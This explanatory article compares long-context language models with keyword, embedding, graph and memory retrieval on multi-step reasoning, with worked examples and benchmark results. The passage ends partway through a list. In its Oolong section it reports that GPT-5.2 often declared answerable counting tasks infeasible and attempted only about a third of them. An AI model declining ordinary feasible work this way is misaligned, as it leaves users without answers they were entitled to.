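# Long-context models versus retrieval and memory systems on hard multi-step reasoning: when a larger context window is not enough

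## The systems being compared and what makes a task hard

A large language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. If a question depends on last month's correspondence, or on something a software agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a command line) found during an earlier job, other software has to supply that material again. That software can put the whole record in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It can also search the record and pass on only the pieces that match best, or have a language model write notes as events happen and later supply the notes instead of the record.

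Prompts can now be long enough that including all the material works for many ordinary tasks. Some records are still too long to fit, which is one reason people build search indexes and note-taking systems. A model may also receive all the relevant pages and fail to connect the information in them. Search can fail too, by returning ten relevant pages without the one that connects them. Researchers have compared these approaches on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, mostly with models older than those on sale in December 2026. The results depend heavily on which kind of difficulty a task contains.

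### Tokens, windows and full-context runs

Language models process text in tokens, which can be single letters, parts of words or whole common words. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters in Gemini models, so 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 English words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once.

By late 2026 nearly all the large laboratories had models with context windows of about one million tokens. The Gemini 4 models Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon each have a limit of 1,048,576 tokens, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which also list windows of one million for Meta's Muse models and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, has a window of one million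 according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, and a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the same figure for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of them. A million tokens is 600,000 to 800,000 words by Google's rule of thumb, or about 2,500 pages based on Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

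A model's advertised context window is larger than the input a user can provide. Gemini 4's limit covers input and output together, and output includes the model's thinking, so a prompt that fills the window leaves the model no room to reason. OpenAI splits the total for GPT-6 Astra into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Chat products can have lower limits than developer platforms. Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens through Anthropic's developer platform but 500,000 in the company's paid chat plans.

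In a full-context run, the experimenters put the whole history or document in the prompt and use no retrieval. This is the natural baseline because the model receives all the text, but it is expensive. Anthropic lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so one question about a 900,000-token history costs $3.60, and a hundred separate questions cost $360. Caching, in which the provider stores the processed text and reuses it for the next call, greatly reduces the cost. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, cached input for that model costs $0.20 per million tokens, compared with the normal price of $8.

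### Keyword search and embedding search

Suppose a shipping firm keeps an archive of 1,000 short office messages, and a clerk asks an assistant why Amira's parcel arrived late. The assistant needs to combine two of the messages to answer.

- The parcel message: "Amira's parcel is aboard the Corvina."
- The rudder message: "The Corvina lay at anchor off Gdansk for nine days with a jammed rudder."

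A hop is one step in a chain of reasoning that links one fact to the next. This question takes two hops, from the parcel to the ship and from the ship to its rudder. The rudder message shares no words with the question. That hardly matters in a full-context run, because 1,000 messages of 20 tokens each fill about 2% of a modern window and both facts reach the model. It becomes a problem when software has to choose which messages the model sees.

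BM25 is a keyword search formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in London in the 1990s. It ranks passages by the query words they share, and gives rare words more weight. For a query Q and a passage D, it adds up one term for every query word q:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) · f(q, D) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(q, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L) ]

IDF(q) = ln( 1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) )

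Here f(q, D) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length, L is the average passage length, N is the number of passages in the archive, and n(q) is the number of passages that contain the word. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2, makes each repetition add less to the score, so a passage with ten uses of "parcel" does not score ten times as high as a passage with one. The constant b, usually 0.75, keeps long passages from scoring higher merely because they contain more words.

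Suppose "Amira" occurs in 20 of the 1,000 messages, "late" in 40, "parcel" in 50 and "arrive" in 60. Suppose also that the software counts "arrived" as "arrive" and ignores very common words such as "why" and "did". For a message of average length that uses each word once, the long fraction equals 1 and the score is the sum of the IDF weights: 3.9 for "Amira", 3.2 for "late", 3.0 for "parcel" and 2.8 for "arrive". Two irrelevant messages then score higher than both useful ones.

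| Message | Words shared with the question | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| "Amira's invoice arrived late again." | Amira, arrive, late | 9.9 |
| "Parcels that arrive late qualify for a refund." | parcel, arrive, late | 9.0 |
| "Amira's parcel is aboard the Corvina." | Amira, parcel | 6.9 |
| "The Corvina lay at anchor off Gdansk for nine days with a jammed rudder." | none | 0 |

The software passes on the k highest-scoring passages, called the "top-k". A small increase in k would add the parcel message, but k would have to exceed 60 to include the rudder message, because at least 60 messages contain one of the query words and all of them rank higher.

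Embedding retrieval replaces shared words with similarity of meaning. An embedding model, itself a neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its training pushes texts with related meanings towards similar directions. The software embeds the query in the same way and ranks passages by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| · |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. As with BM25, the top k passages go into the prompt. In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared keyword, embedding, graph and memory systems, setting k to 10 for questions about knowledge and to 3 for tasks that require actions.

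Embeddings can match different wordings of the same idea, so "shipment delayed" would now match "parcel late". The rudder message also scores slightly higher, since ships, anchors and parcels all relate to transport. But the question does not contain the name Corvina, and nothing in its vector distinguishes this ship from any other in the archive. Dozens of messages about late parcels are probably closer to the question. Whether the rudder message makes the top ten depends mostly on how many competing messages the archive contains.

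A second search would solve the problem. Once a system has found the parcel message, it can search for "Corvina", and BM25 will rank the rudder message near the top because few messages name the ship. A system that searches only once, with the user's own words, never searches for the ship's name. Using BM25 or embedding search over the unaltered history is plain retrieval. Research papers often call it naive RAG, after "retrieval-augmented generation", the general name for supplying a model with retrieved text.

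### Graph retrieval

Graph retrieval connects facts earlier, when the software builds its index. A language model reads the archive piece by piece and records the facts it finds as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Amira's parcel, is aboard, Corvina), (Corvina, anchored off, Gdansk) and (Corvina, had, jammed rudder). The entities become nodes in a network, and the relations become the edges between them. Both messages mention the Corvina, so the ship's node links them however a later question is worded.

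GraphRAG, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2024, groups the nodes at several levels of detail into communities, which are clusters with many links inside and few to the outside. A language model writes a summary of each community. For a broad question, the model uses each batch of summaries to write a partial answer and rate its usefulness, then merges the highest-rated answers. For a question about one particular thing, GraphRAG starts from the entities that best match the question and gathers their neighbours, source passages and community summaries. In the shipping archive, the summary for the ship's community might record that a jammed rudder delayed the Corvina and its parcels for nine days, so that one text contains the whole explanation. If the ship carried four hundred parcels, though, the summary is unlikely to mention Amira's, and the answer then depends on the search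 that starts from matching entities.

HippoRAG, a system from researchers at Ohio State University and Stanford, also published in 2024, has no need of summaries for this. It finds the entities in the question, matches them to nodes in the graph and runs personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. The algorithm amounts to a random walk. At each step the walker either follows a random edge from its current node or jumps back to the question's entities, and a node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. In symbols,

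p = (1 − c) · v + c · W · p

where p holds the scores, v puts all its weight on the question's entities, W gives the chances of moving from each node to its neighbours, and c is the probability of following an edge instead of jumping back. HippoRAG's default is c = 0.5.

Solving the equation for the example's four nodes, starting from Amira's parcel, gives scores of 10/18 for the parcel, 6/18 for the Corvina, and 1/18 each for Gdansk and the jammed rudder. HippoRAG then scores each passage by summing the scores of the entities it mentions. The parcel message scores 16/18 and the rudder message 8/18, while a message about somebody else's refund, with no link to any of these nodes, scores 0. The rudder message, which tied for last under BM25, now ranks second.

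In practice, a graph system can retrieve more of the evidence a model needs along with a lot of irrelevant text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemGraphRAG*, compared plain retrieval with three graph systems on a set of medical questions. They measured recall, the extent to which the retrieved text covers the evidence a question needs, and relevance, the extent to which that text bears on the question. With GFM-RAG, one of the graph systems, recall was 84.3%, compared with 71.8% for plain retrieval, but relevance was only 38.5%, compared with 62.9%, and the answers were worse.

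Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to how software builds the graph. The extracting model handles each piece of text in isolation, so it picks up facts unrelated to the archive's subject, records contradictions without detecting them, and enters one entity under several names. In the shipping archive, a clerk who wrote "our vessel" instead of "the Corvina" could break the chain. HippoRAG adds edges between nodes with similar names, which would help with "MV Corvina" but probably not with "our vessel". Wu and colleagues also tried filtering out triples with rare patterns. At a filtering rate of 40%, accuracy went from 64.85% to 65.28%. That gain is too small to mean much alone, but it suggests that the discarded facts had contributed nothing. Wu and colleagues were presenting a rival way to build graphs, so they had a reason to look for faults in existing ones, but earlier benchmarks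 had also found that graph systems did worse than plain retrieval.

### Memory systems

A memory system is software that writes, updates and retrieves notes about past interactions, usually with a language model doing the writing. The backbone is the model that answers the question, whatever memory is attached to it. To compare very different designs fairly, Wang and colleagues reduced each to two operations. "Utilize" takes the current question or situation and returns material for the prompt, and "update" incorporates new information into the store.

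To write to memory, Mem0, as its developers described it in 2025, has a language model read the latest exchange, a running summary and the last few messages, and extract short factual statements. For each new statement, Mem0 finds the stored statements with the closest embeddings, and the model chooses whether to add the new statement, use it to revise an old one, delete an old one that it contradicts, or do nothing. To read from memory, Mem0 runs an embedding search over the stored statements. In the example, it would probably store "Amira's parcel is aboard the Corvina" and "The Corvina lost nine days to a jammed rudder" as separate statements. The clerk's question would then leave the same gap as before, but between shorter texts.

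A-MEM, also from 2025, adds links between memories. It is based on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping cross-referenced index cards. For each new memory, a language model writes a note with keywords, tags and a sentence of context. The software finds the most similar existing notes, and the model chooses which of them to link to the new one. The model may also rewrite the context and tags of those older notes to reflect the new one. When the rudder message arrives, the search probably finds the parcel note, because both name the Corvina, and the model links the two notes. Later, the clerk's question matches the parcel note by similarity, and the system retrieves the rudder note through the link.

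So a memory system can make a hop when it writes a note, before anyone has asked the question. A writer that saw both messages might store the conclusion, "Amira's parcel is late because the Corvina's rudder jammed", which would turn a two-hop question into a simple lookup. But the writer has to select what to keep before the questions are known. It may leave out the nine days, and then the notes can't answer a question about how long the ship was stuck, although the original message could. A mistake in a note also persists, and the backbone may not have the original message to check it against.

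These notes all hold facts, whereas procedural memory stores strategies. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) keeps a "playbook" of short entries. After each attempt at a task, one model call works out what went right or wrong, and another turns the lessons into new or amended entries. It leaves the other entries alone so that the playbook doesn't lose detail through repeated rewriting. ReasoningBank distils attempts, including failed ones, into items with a title, a short description and the lesson, and an embedding search picks out items for the next task. Neither system would store anything about Amira's parcel, but after a few similar complaints, either might store the advice "To explain a late parcel, find out which ship carries it, then search for the ship's name." This advice prompts the backbone to run the second search, so it is quite valuable if the backbone has a search tool and useless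 otherwise.

### Four sources of difficulty

Length is the simplest of them. If the archive grows from 1,000 messages to 100,000, it reaches about two million tokens, too many for a full-context run with any of the windows listed above. Search also gets worse, because there are more messages about late parcels and it still returns only ten results. But the reasoning is no more complicated, since the clerk's question still takes two hops.

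Adding hops makes a question harder at any context length. Answering "Which firm last serviced the part that delayed Amira's parcel?" requires a third message, perhaps one about a shipyard's work on the Corvina's steering gear in March, which again shares almost no words with the question.

Facts also change. Suppose a later message reports that Amira's parcel moved to another ship, the Halcyon, before the Corvina reached Gdansk. A full-context run includes both messages in order, and the model has to use the later one. BM25 ignores order and may return either. A graph can end up placing the parcel on both ships at once. Wu and colleagues call this a temporal conflict, in which the graph records a state that varies over time but not when it held. Mem0's update step is meant for such cases, but it works only if the software retrieves the old statement for comparison and the model recognises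 the contradiction. A failure is hard to spot because the assistant will give a coherent account of a jammed rudder on a ship that the parcel had already left.

The last source of difficulty is knowledge that no single passage states and that a system has to generalise from earlier tasks. An episode is one complete attempt at one task, such as handling one customer's complaint. Over forty complaints, a clerk might notice that parcels booked after noon on a Friday always miss the weekend sailing. No message states this rule, so a search can return some of the forty cases but not the rule, unless something wrote it down after an earlier episode. Knowledge is accumulated when later episodes can use what earlier ones revealed. Wang and colleagues separate in-episode memory, which a system builds and uses within one attempt, from cross-episode memory, which should keep what is reusable and drop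 details that mattered only once.

### How errors compound

A simple calculation illustrates why extra steps make a task so much harder. Suppose a question needs k facts and one reasoning step for each. The system finds each fact with probability r and carries out each step correctly with probability s. If all these events are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability (rs)^k. With r = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the system finds a fact and reasons correctly from it 85.5% of the time, but its chance of completing the whole chain is about 63% for three steps and 21% for ten.

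| Steps | r = 0.9, s = 0.95 | Evidence always found (r = 1, s = 0.95) | Reasoning always right (r = 0.9, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 90% | 81% |
| 3 | 63% | 86% | 73% |
| 5 | 46% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 21% | 60% | 35% |

Experimenters can measure retrieval failures and reasoning failures separately. In an oracle run, they give the model the correct evidence, so r is 1 and any remaining errors come from reasoning. They can also measure how often the search achieves full coverage, meaning that it retrieves every piece of evidence the question needs. Under the assumptions above, this happens with probability r^k, so a system that finds each fact 90% of the time would achieve full coverage on only about 35% of ten-fact questions.

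The assumption of independence fails in several ways, which do not all change the success rate in the same direction. Facts in the same passage are retrieved together or not at all, which makes complete success more likely than the formula predicts. Questions also vary in difficulty. If every link holds in half of all questions, and each link holds 71% of the time in the other half, the average link still holds 85.5% of the time, but ten-step questions succeed about 52% of the time rather than the 21% the formula predicts. A model may also search again when its findings do not fit together, or find the answer by another route.

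However, a single figure for r can make a system look better than it is. The fact that links the chain is often the hardest to find, as in the shipping example. If a search returns the parcel message 99% of the time and the rudder message 30% of the time, it returns both at most 30% of the time. Early mistakes also lead to later ones, because a model that picks the wrong ship at the first hop will search for the wrong name at the second.

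r and s are linked, because retrieving more text raises the chance of including the needed fact but also gives the model more irrelevant material to reason through. In the graph systems that Wu and colleagues tested, the loss from the extra material outweighed the gain. A full-context run is the extreme case. If the record fits in the window, r is 1, and the result depends on how far s drops with the rest of the record in the prompt. A full-context run beats a retrieval system with r = 0.9 and s = 0.95 if its own s stays above 0.855, for a chain of any length.

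## Tests in which everything needed fits in the window

Researchers can directly measure how much unnecessary text in a prompt worsens a model's reasoning. They take a problem the model solves in a short prompt, add irrelevant text, and give the model the problem again.

### The same problem in a longer prompt

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split each problem into evidence and a question and put up to about 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The evidence stayed in one block at the start of the prompt, where models find text most easily. The tasks were school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short programming problems and an exercise in adding up three of 50 variables whose values were given.

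In a separate run, the models had to recite the evidence and question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without filler. Its accuracy in answering them still fell by 24.2%.

The filler in that run was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. The losses were generally smaller, but Llama still lost 48% on the adding exercise. The researchers then masked the filler so that the model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, could not reach it. The prompt now differed from the short version only in that the question was up to 30,000 positions further from the evidence. Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on the adding exercise and from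 57.3% to 7.3% on programming.

Du and colleagues link this to training, which biases models towards some positions in the text. But the distance between the evidence and the question can't be the whole explanation. When they put the spaces first and the evidence directly before the question, Llama still lost up to 20%, and Mistral-7B, another small open model, lost up to 17%.

Larger commercial models of that period did much better. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still got every addition right. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini gained 6. Claude lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but Du and colleagues did not run the recitation test on commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so the results don't show whether Claude failed to find the evidence or failed to use it. Claude's figures for addition and programming are also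 identical at every length, which looks like a copying error. All of these models are old as of December 2026, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a current model.

Du and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then answers from a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's mathematics score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a standard long-document test. In effect, the model does its own retrieval, which can help even when the whole record fits in the window, provided the recitation includes all the relevant evidence.

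### When every line counts

Du and colleagues kept the evidence in one place, but many real questions depend on evidence spread over the whole record, as when a manager asks which kind of complaint grew fastest last year. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a two-part test of such questions.

The synthetic part fills the prompt with short texts such as phone messages, news headlines and app reviews, each with a date and a user number. The model has to label each text, for example as spam or not spam, and then answer questions about the totals, such as which label is most common and whether it became more common after a certain date. Each text is easy to label, but the answers depend on nearly all of them. The other part consists of transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show whose cast plays Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells. Fans had already counted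 these by hand, which gave Bertsch and colleagues reliable answers.

A later revision of the paper has scores for 20 models. These are five of the stronger ones:

| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
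| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Besides length, the number of things to count and the scoring rule also contribute to the steep decline. A prompt here contains roughly 140 phone messages at 8,000 tokens and 2,200 at 128,000. A numerical answer that is off by n earns 0.75ⁿ, so a model that miscounts by 2% earns 0.75 when the true count is 50 and about 0.01 when it is 800.

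The models' mislabelling of texts explains little of the loss. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to every text, four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger on longer inputs. The difficulty was in picking out the relevant lines and adding them up.

Some models left many questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, a quarter of its window, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning in 64% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 45%. DeepSeek-R1 scored below random guessing on the synthetic part for the same reason. GPT-5.2 often declared the task infeasible. It attempted only 32% of the questions at 256,000 tokens and got 52.8% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. Over all questions, that is about 17% for GPT-5.2 and 37% for GPT-5. A low score on this test can therefore result from running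 out of output tokens or declining to answer, as well as from an inability to count.

Retrieval did not help GPT-5 in a test by Bertsch and colleagues, who gave it a BM25 search tool over individual lines of dialogue, the ability to run code, and up to five steps. This agent scored 16 points lower on one transcript, and almost 18 points lower on two, than GPT-5 with the full text in its prompt. If an answer depends on dozens of scattered details, a search that misses a few of them gives the wrong total.

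### Scores near a million tokens

Laboratories usually demonstrate long context with tests that fill most of the window. One is MRCR, short for multi-round coreference resolution. The prompt is a long conversation in which a user makes near-identical requests several times, for example for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce a particular one, such as the third. In the hardest version there are eight matching items. OpenAI published these scores with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026:

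| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

The newest models can find a specified passage almost anywhere in a full window, but MRCR requires little more than finding passages and counting to eight. Bertsch and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR but fell far behind GPT-5 on their own test.

GraphWalks requires more reasoning. The prompt lists the links of a large network. In the easier "parents" task, the model lists every node that links directly to a given node. In the harder task, it performs a breadth-first search, working outwards from a starting node and reporting the nodes it reaches at a given distance. The score, F1, combines the share of reported nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model reported.

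The newest scores come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. According to Agentpedia, a reference site on AI coding tools, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents task at a million tokens, so with prompts of the same length, it scored about 18 points lower when it had to follow links outwards than when it had to list direct ones.

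Models of similar age differ widely on Graphwalks. LLM Stats' leaderboard page *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.4% for GPT-5.5 on graphs above 128,000 tokens. Newer Claude scores may not follow soon, because the long-context part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, contains only ProgramBench, a different test.

### More hops in a short prompt

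The effects of prompt length and number of hops are easier to separate when the prompt is short and only the number of hops changes. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) tested open models this way with reasoning switched off, so they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

The first test uses a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, with about 80 links listed in the prompt. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly named a direct neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two hops away only 9–40% of the time. None of the 15 models correctly listed all the nodes two hops away in more than 12% of cases. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether a particular node was exactly three hops away.

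The second test uses chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as a film's director and that director's year of birth. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name so the models could not answer from memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered every question correctly at two hops, and each scored at least 94% at three hops.

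These chains are easier than the network because the question gives the relation to follow at each step, and each relation leads to one answer. In the network, a node has three neighbours on average, and the model must also exclude any node reachable by a shorter path.

Accuracy on the chains fell quickly beyond three hops. Kimi got 99% right at three hops, 81% at four, 58% at five and 29% at six. DeepSeek was down to chance at five hops and Nemotron at six. If each hop had the same independent chance of failure, Kimi's 99% at three hops would imply 98% at six, not 29%, so later hops fail more often than early ones. A plausible reason is that a model without written reasoning has to complete the whole chain within a fixed number of layers of computation.

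Detkov and colleagues also asked about real entities without giving the facts in the prompt, keeping only chains for which the model knew every fact. Accuracy was 37–64% at two hops and at most 12% from four hops on. Including the facts in the prompt, still with real names, raised the three models' accuracy at six hops to 36–71%.

### What changes when the model can reason

Written reasoning should help most with this weakness. A model that writes "the parcel is aboard the Corvina" has turned a two-hop question into a one-hop question about the Corvina, and it can repeat this step as often as needed. Detkov and colleagues report no runs with reasoning switched on, so how much it would help on their questions is unknown.

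GraphWalks and ImplicitHop can be compared only indirectly. Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 79.4 on a GraphWalks network that filled a million tokens, while the models in ImplicitHop could not reliably search a network of 60 nodes. F1 gives credit for a partly correct list, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap. Written reasoning may account for much of it, but the models also differ in other ways, so the two tests cannot show how much.

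In direct comparisons on counting tasks, reasoning helped less when the input was longer and there was more to count. Bertsch and colleagues tested a reasoning version and an ordinary version of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B. On the synthetic questions, the reasoning version scored 59.0 and the ordinary one 42.3 at 8,000 tokens, compared with 34.5 and 21.1 at 64,000 tokens. For GPT-5-nano, a high reasoning setting beat a low one on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that the model labels every line in its reasoning when there is room and stops doing so when there isn't.

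### CL-bench: learning rules from the prompt

Counting messages and following links require only simple operations. In practice, a prompt often contains an unfamiliar set of rules, such as a product manual or a company's procedures, that the model has to learn before it can do anything useful. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University published CL-bench, which tests this kind of learning.

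The benchmark has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or chose recent and obscure documents that models were unlikely to have seen in training. When Dou and colleagues tested a model without the context, it solved less than 1% of the tasks. The average input is about 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000, so everything fits easily in a modern window and retrieval is unnecessary.

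There are four categories of context:

- **Domain knowledge reasoning:** the model applies specialist knowledge, for instance to decide a case under invented laws.
- **Rule system application:** the model works within a new formal system, such as a game or a programming language.
- **Procedural task execution:** the model follows a manual or workflow.
- **Empirical discovery and simulation:** the model has to find regularities in data or reason inside a simulated environment.

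About half of CL-bench's tasks come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. EvoMemBench later reused its tasks in sequence to test memory across episodes.

GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, GPT-5.2 18.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 15.8%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. All ran with reasoning on. More reasoning helped only slightly. GPT-5.1 rose from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort, and GPT-5.2 did worse at high effort in some subcategories.

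Every model scored lowest on empirical discovery and simulation, where GPT-5.1 solved 18.1% of tasks. The kind of work seems to matter more than the subject. Within law, Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points higher on finding and applying explicit provisions than on giving advice about a messy situation.

Success rates also fell as inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs over 120,000 tokens than on those under 15,000. (Dou and colleagues do not explain how inputs could exceed 120,000 tokens when their stated maximum is 65,000.) The longer inputs contain more rules to learn, not just padding, so the fall does not measure the effect of length alone.

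### What the scoring rule does to the numbers

A task in CL-bench counts as solved only if the answer passes every one of its rubrics. In one example from Dou and colleagues, about a fictional drone company, a user wants hazardous goods delivered urgently in gusting wind and tells the model to call a function that overrides the safety checks, but no such function exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its alternative plan left out the mandatory request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer passed two of the four rubrics, so it scored zero.

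The average task has 16.6 rubrics. If failures are independent, the chances of passing them compound like the steps of a reasoning chain:

| Chance of passing each rubric | 5 rubrics | 17 rubrics | 74 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 17% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 77% | 42% | 2% |
| 99% | 95% | 84% | 48% |

A model that satisfies each rubric 95% of the time would solve only about 42% of typical tasks, and almost none of those with 74 rubrics, the maximum for a domain knowledge task. A model that scores 23.7% may therefore have understood more than a quarter of what it read.

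Real results are less extreme than the formula suggests. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, a follow-up by Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.1 at medium effort passed 76.0% of all rubrics and solved 22.55% of tasks. If failures were independent, a 76% rubric pass rate would mean solving about 1% of tasks. Failures evidently cluster, so the model gets some tasks entirely right and fails many rubrics on others.

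The rule also magnifies grading errors. GPT-5.1 is also the grader, and when people checked 100 answers, Dou and colleagues found its judgements more than 90% accurate. If a grader wrongly rejects just 1% of satisfied rubrics, about 16% of perfect 17-rubric answers will fail. This alone may put scores near 100% out of reach, but it matters little for a model scoring 24%.

Neither CL-bench paper tested the models on sale in December 2026. Another test, Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, suggests that this kind of work is still difficult for them. Its questions are about long, fragmented medical records like those insurance reviewers read. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. Sonnet 5.5 leads on a separate measure of completeness, with 64.8%.

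### Why twelve methods barely helped

In July 2026, Zhong and colleagues tested whether better retrieval or a second look would improve GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench, as it should if models fail because they overlook relevant passages. Some of the twelve methods they tried, including GraphRAG and a memory system called SimpleMem, searched or reorganised the context. Others had the model reflect on its answer, check it against criteria it had written itself, or retrieve repeatedly. Putting the whole context in the prompt scored 22.55%. The twelve methods scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, with GraphRAG the highest and SimpleMem at 20.0%.

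Small differences in that range mean little. Zhong and colleagues say they ran every method on the full benchmark, but almost all of the twelve methods' category scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 108, 89, 70 and 33, which add up to 300. If the scores come from 300 tasks, the standard error is roughly 2.4 points, and no method is clearly better or worse than the full-context run.

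Zhong and colleagues then examined what the answers lacked, distinguishing content (what an answer states) from specifications (local rules about its form, procedure or required checks). In one example, a model must log anomalies in a stream of events, and a rule elsewhere in the 40,000-token context requires an exact warning flag when an event number is skipped. A model that notices the skipped number but omits the flag has the content right but fails the task.

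By their count, 55.4% of the rubrics test specifications, 22.6% test content and the rest are ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications can be inferred from the user's request, but 95.5% can be traced to the request or the context. This would explain why search performs poorly, since it retrieves text that resembles the request and the specifications usually don't. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single rubric, and 75.3% of those rubrics tested specifications.

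That evidence is weaker than it first appears, because GPT-5.1 was slightly better at following local rules than at getting the content right. It passed 76.7% of specification rubrics and 73.4% of content rubrics. Specification rubrics account for most of the failures largely because there are so many of them. Still, they do seem to be what keeps a nearly correct answer from being correct.

An intervention by Zhong and colleagues provides better evidence for the diagnosis. Before attempting the task, the model read the context and listed every requirement a valid answer must meet. It then drafted an answer, checked the draft against each item and repaired any violations. The model never saw the benchmark's rubrics. This procedure, which they call PSCI, takes four model calls instead of one. It raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3% and the smaller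 Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%.

The extra calls alone do not explain the gain. GPT-5.1 scored 23.0% when it reflected on its answer without such a list. It scored 26.1% when it wrote the list but did no checking or repair, and a list written for a different task lowered the score to 19.8%. The full procedure reached only 23.7% when the model drafted its answer before writing the list, perhaps because a finished draft is hard to restructure.

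Even with PSCI, GPT-5.1 failed more than 70% of the tasks. For 83% of the rubrics it still missed, GPT-5.1 already had the requirement on its own list but did not carry it out in the final answer.

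## EvoMemBench: using knowledge gathered over earlier episodes

CL-bench grades each task separately, but people often give a model one job after another from the same manual or rulebook. If a model omits a mandatory check from its first answer and software records the mistake, its second answer could include the check. EvoMemBench is one of the few benchmarks that measure this kind of improvement.

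### Two axes

Wang and colleagues divide memory tasks in two ways. The first axis is scope, meaning whether memory lasts for one episode or carries over to later ones. The second is content. Knowledge covers facts, constraints and rules that help a model answer, while execution covers what helps it act, such as progress so far, the output of tools and routines that worked. Existing benchmarks supplied the tasks for all four combinations:

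| | Within one episode | Across episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1,200 questions about facts that arrive in blocks | 884 tasks from CL-bench |
| Execution | 200 tool-use tasks spread over several turns | 200 tool-use tasks, 270 web searches and 200 household tasks in a text simulation |

The benchmark compares three models without memory (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from 2025) and 15 memory methods that all use DeepSeek-V3.2 as the backbone. Two of the methods only compress the current interaction, so Wang and colleagues left them out of the cross-episode tests. That leaves thirteen, and the first section described seven of them: BM25, embedding retrieval, GraphRAG, Mem0, A-MEM, ACE and ReasoningBank. The other six are:

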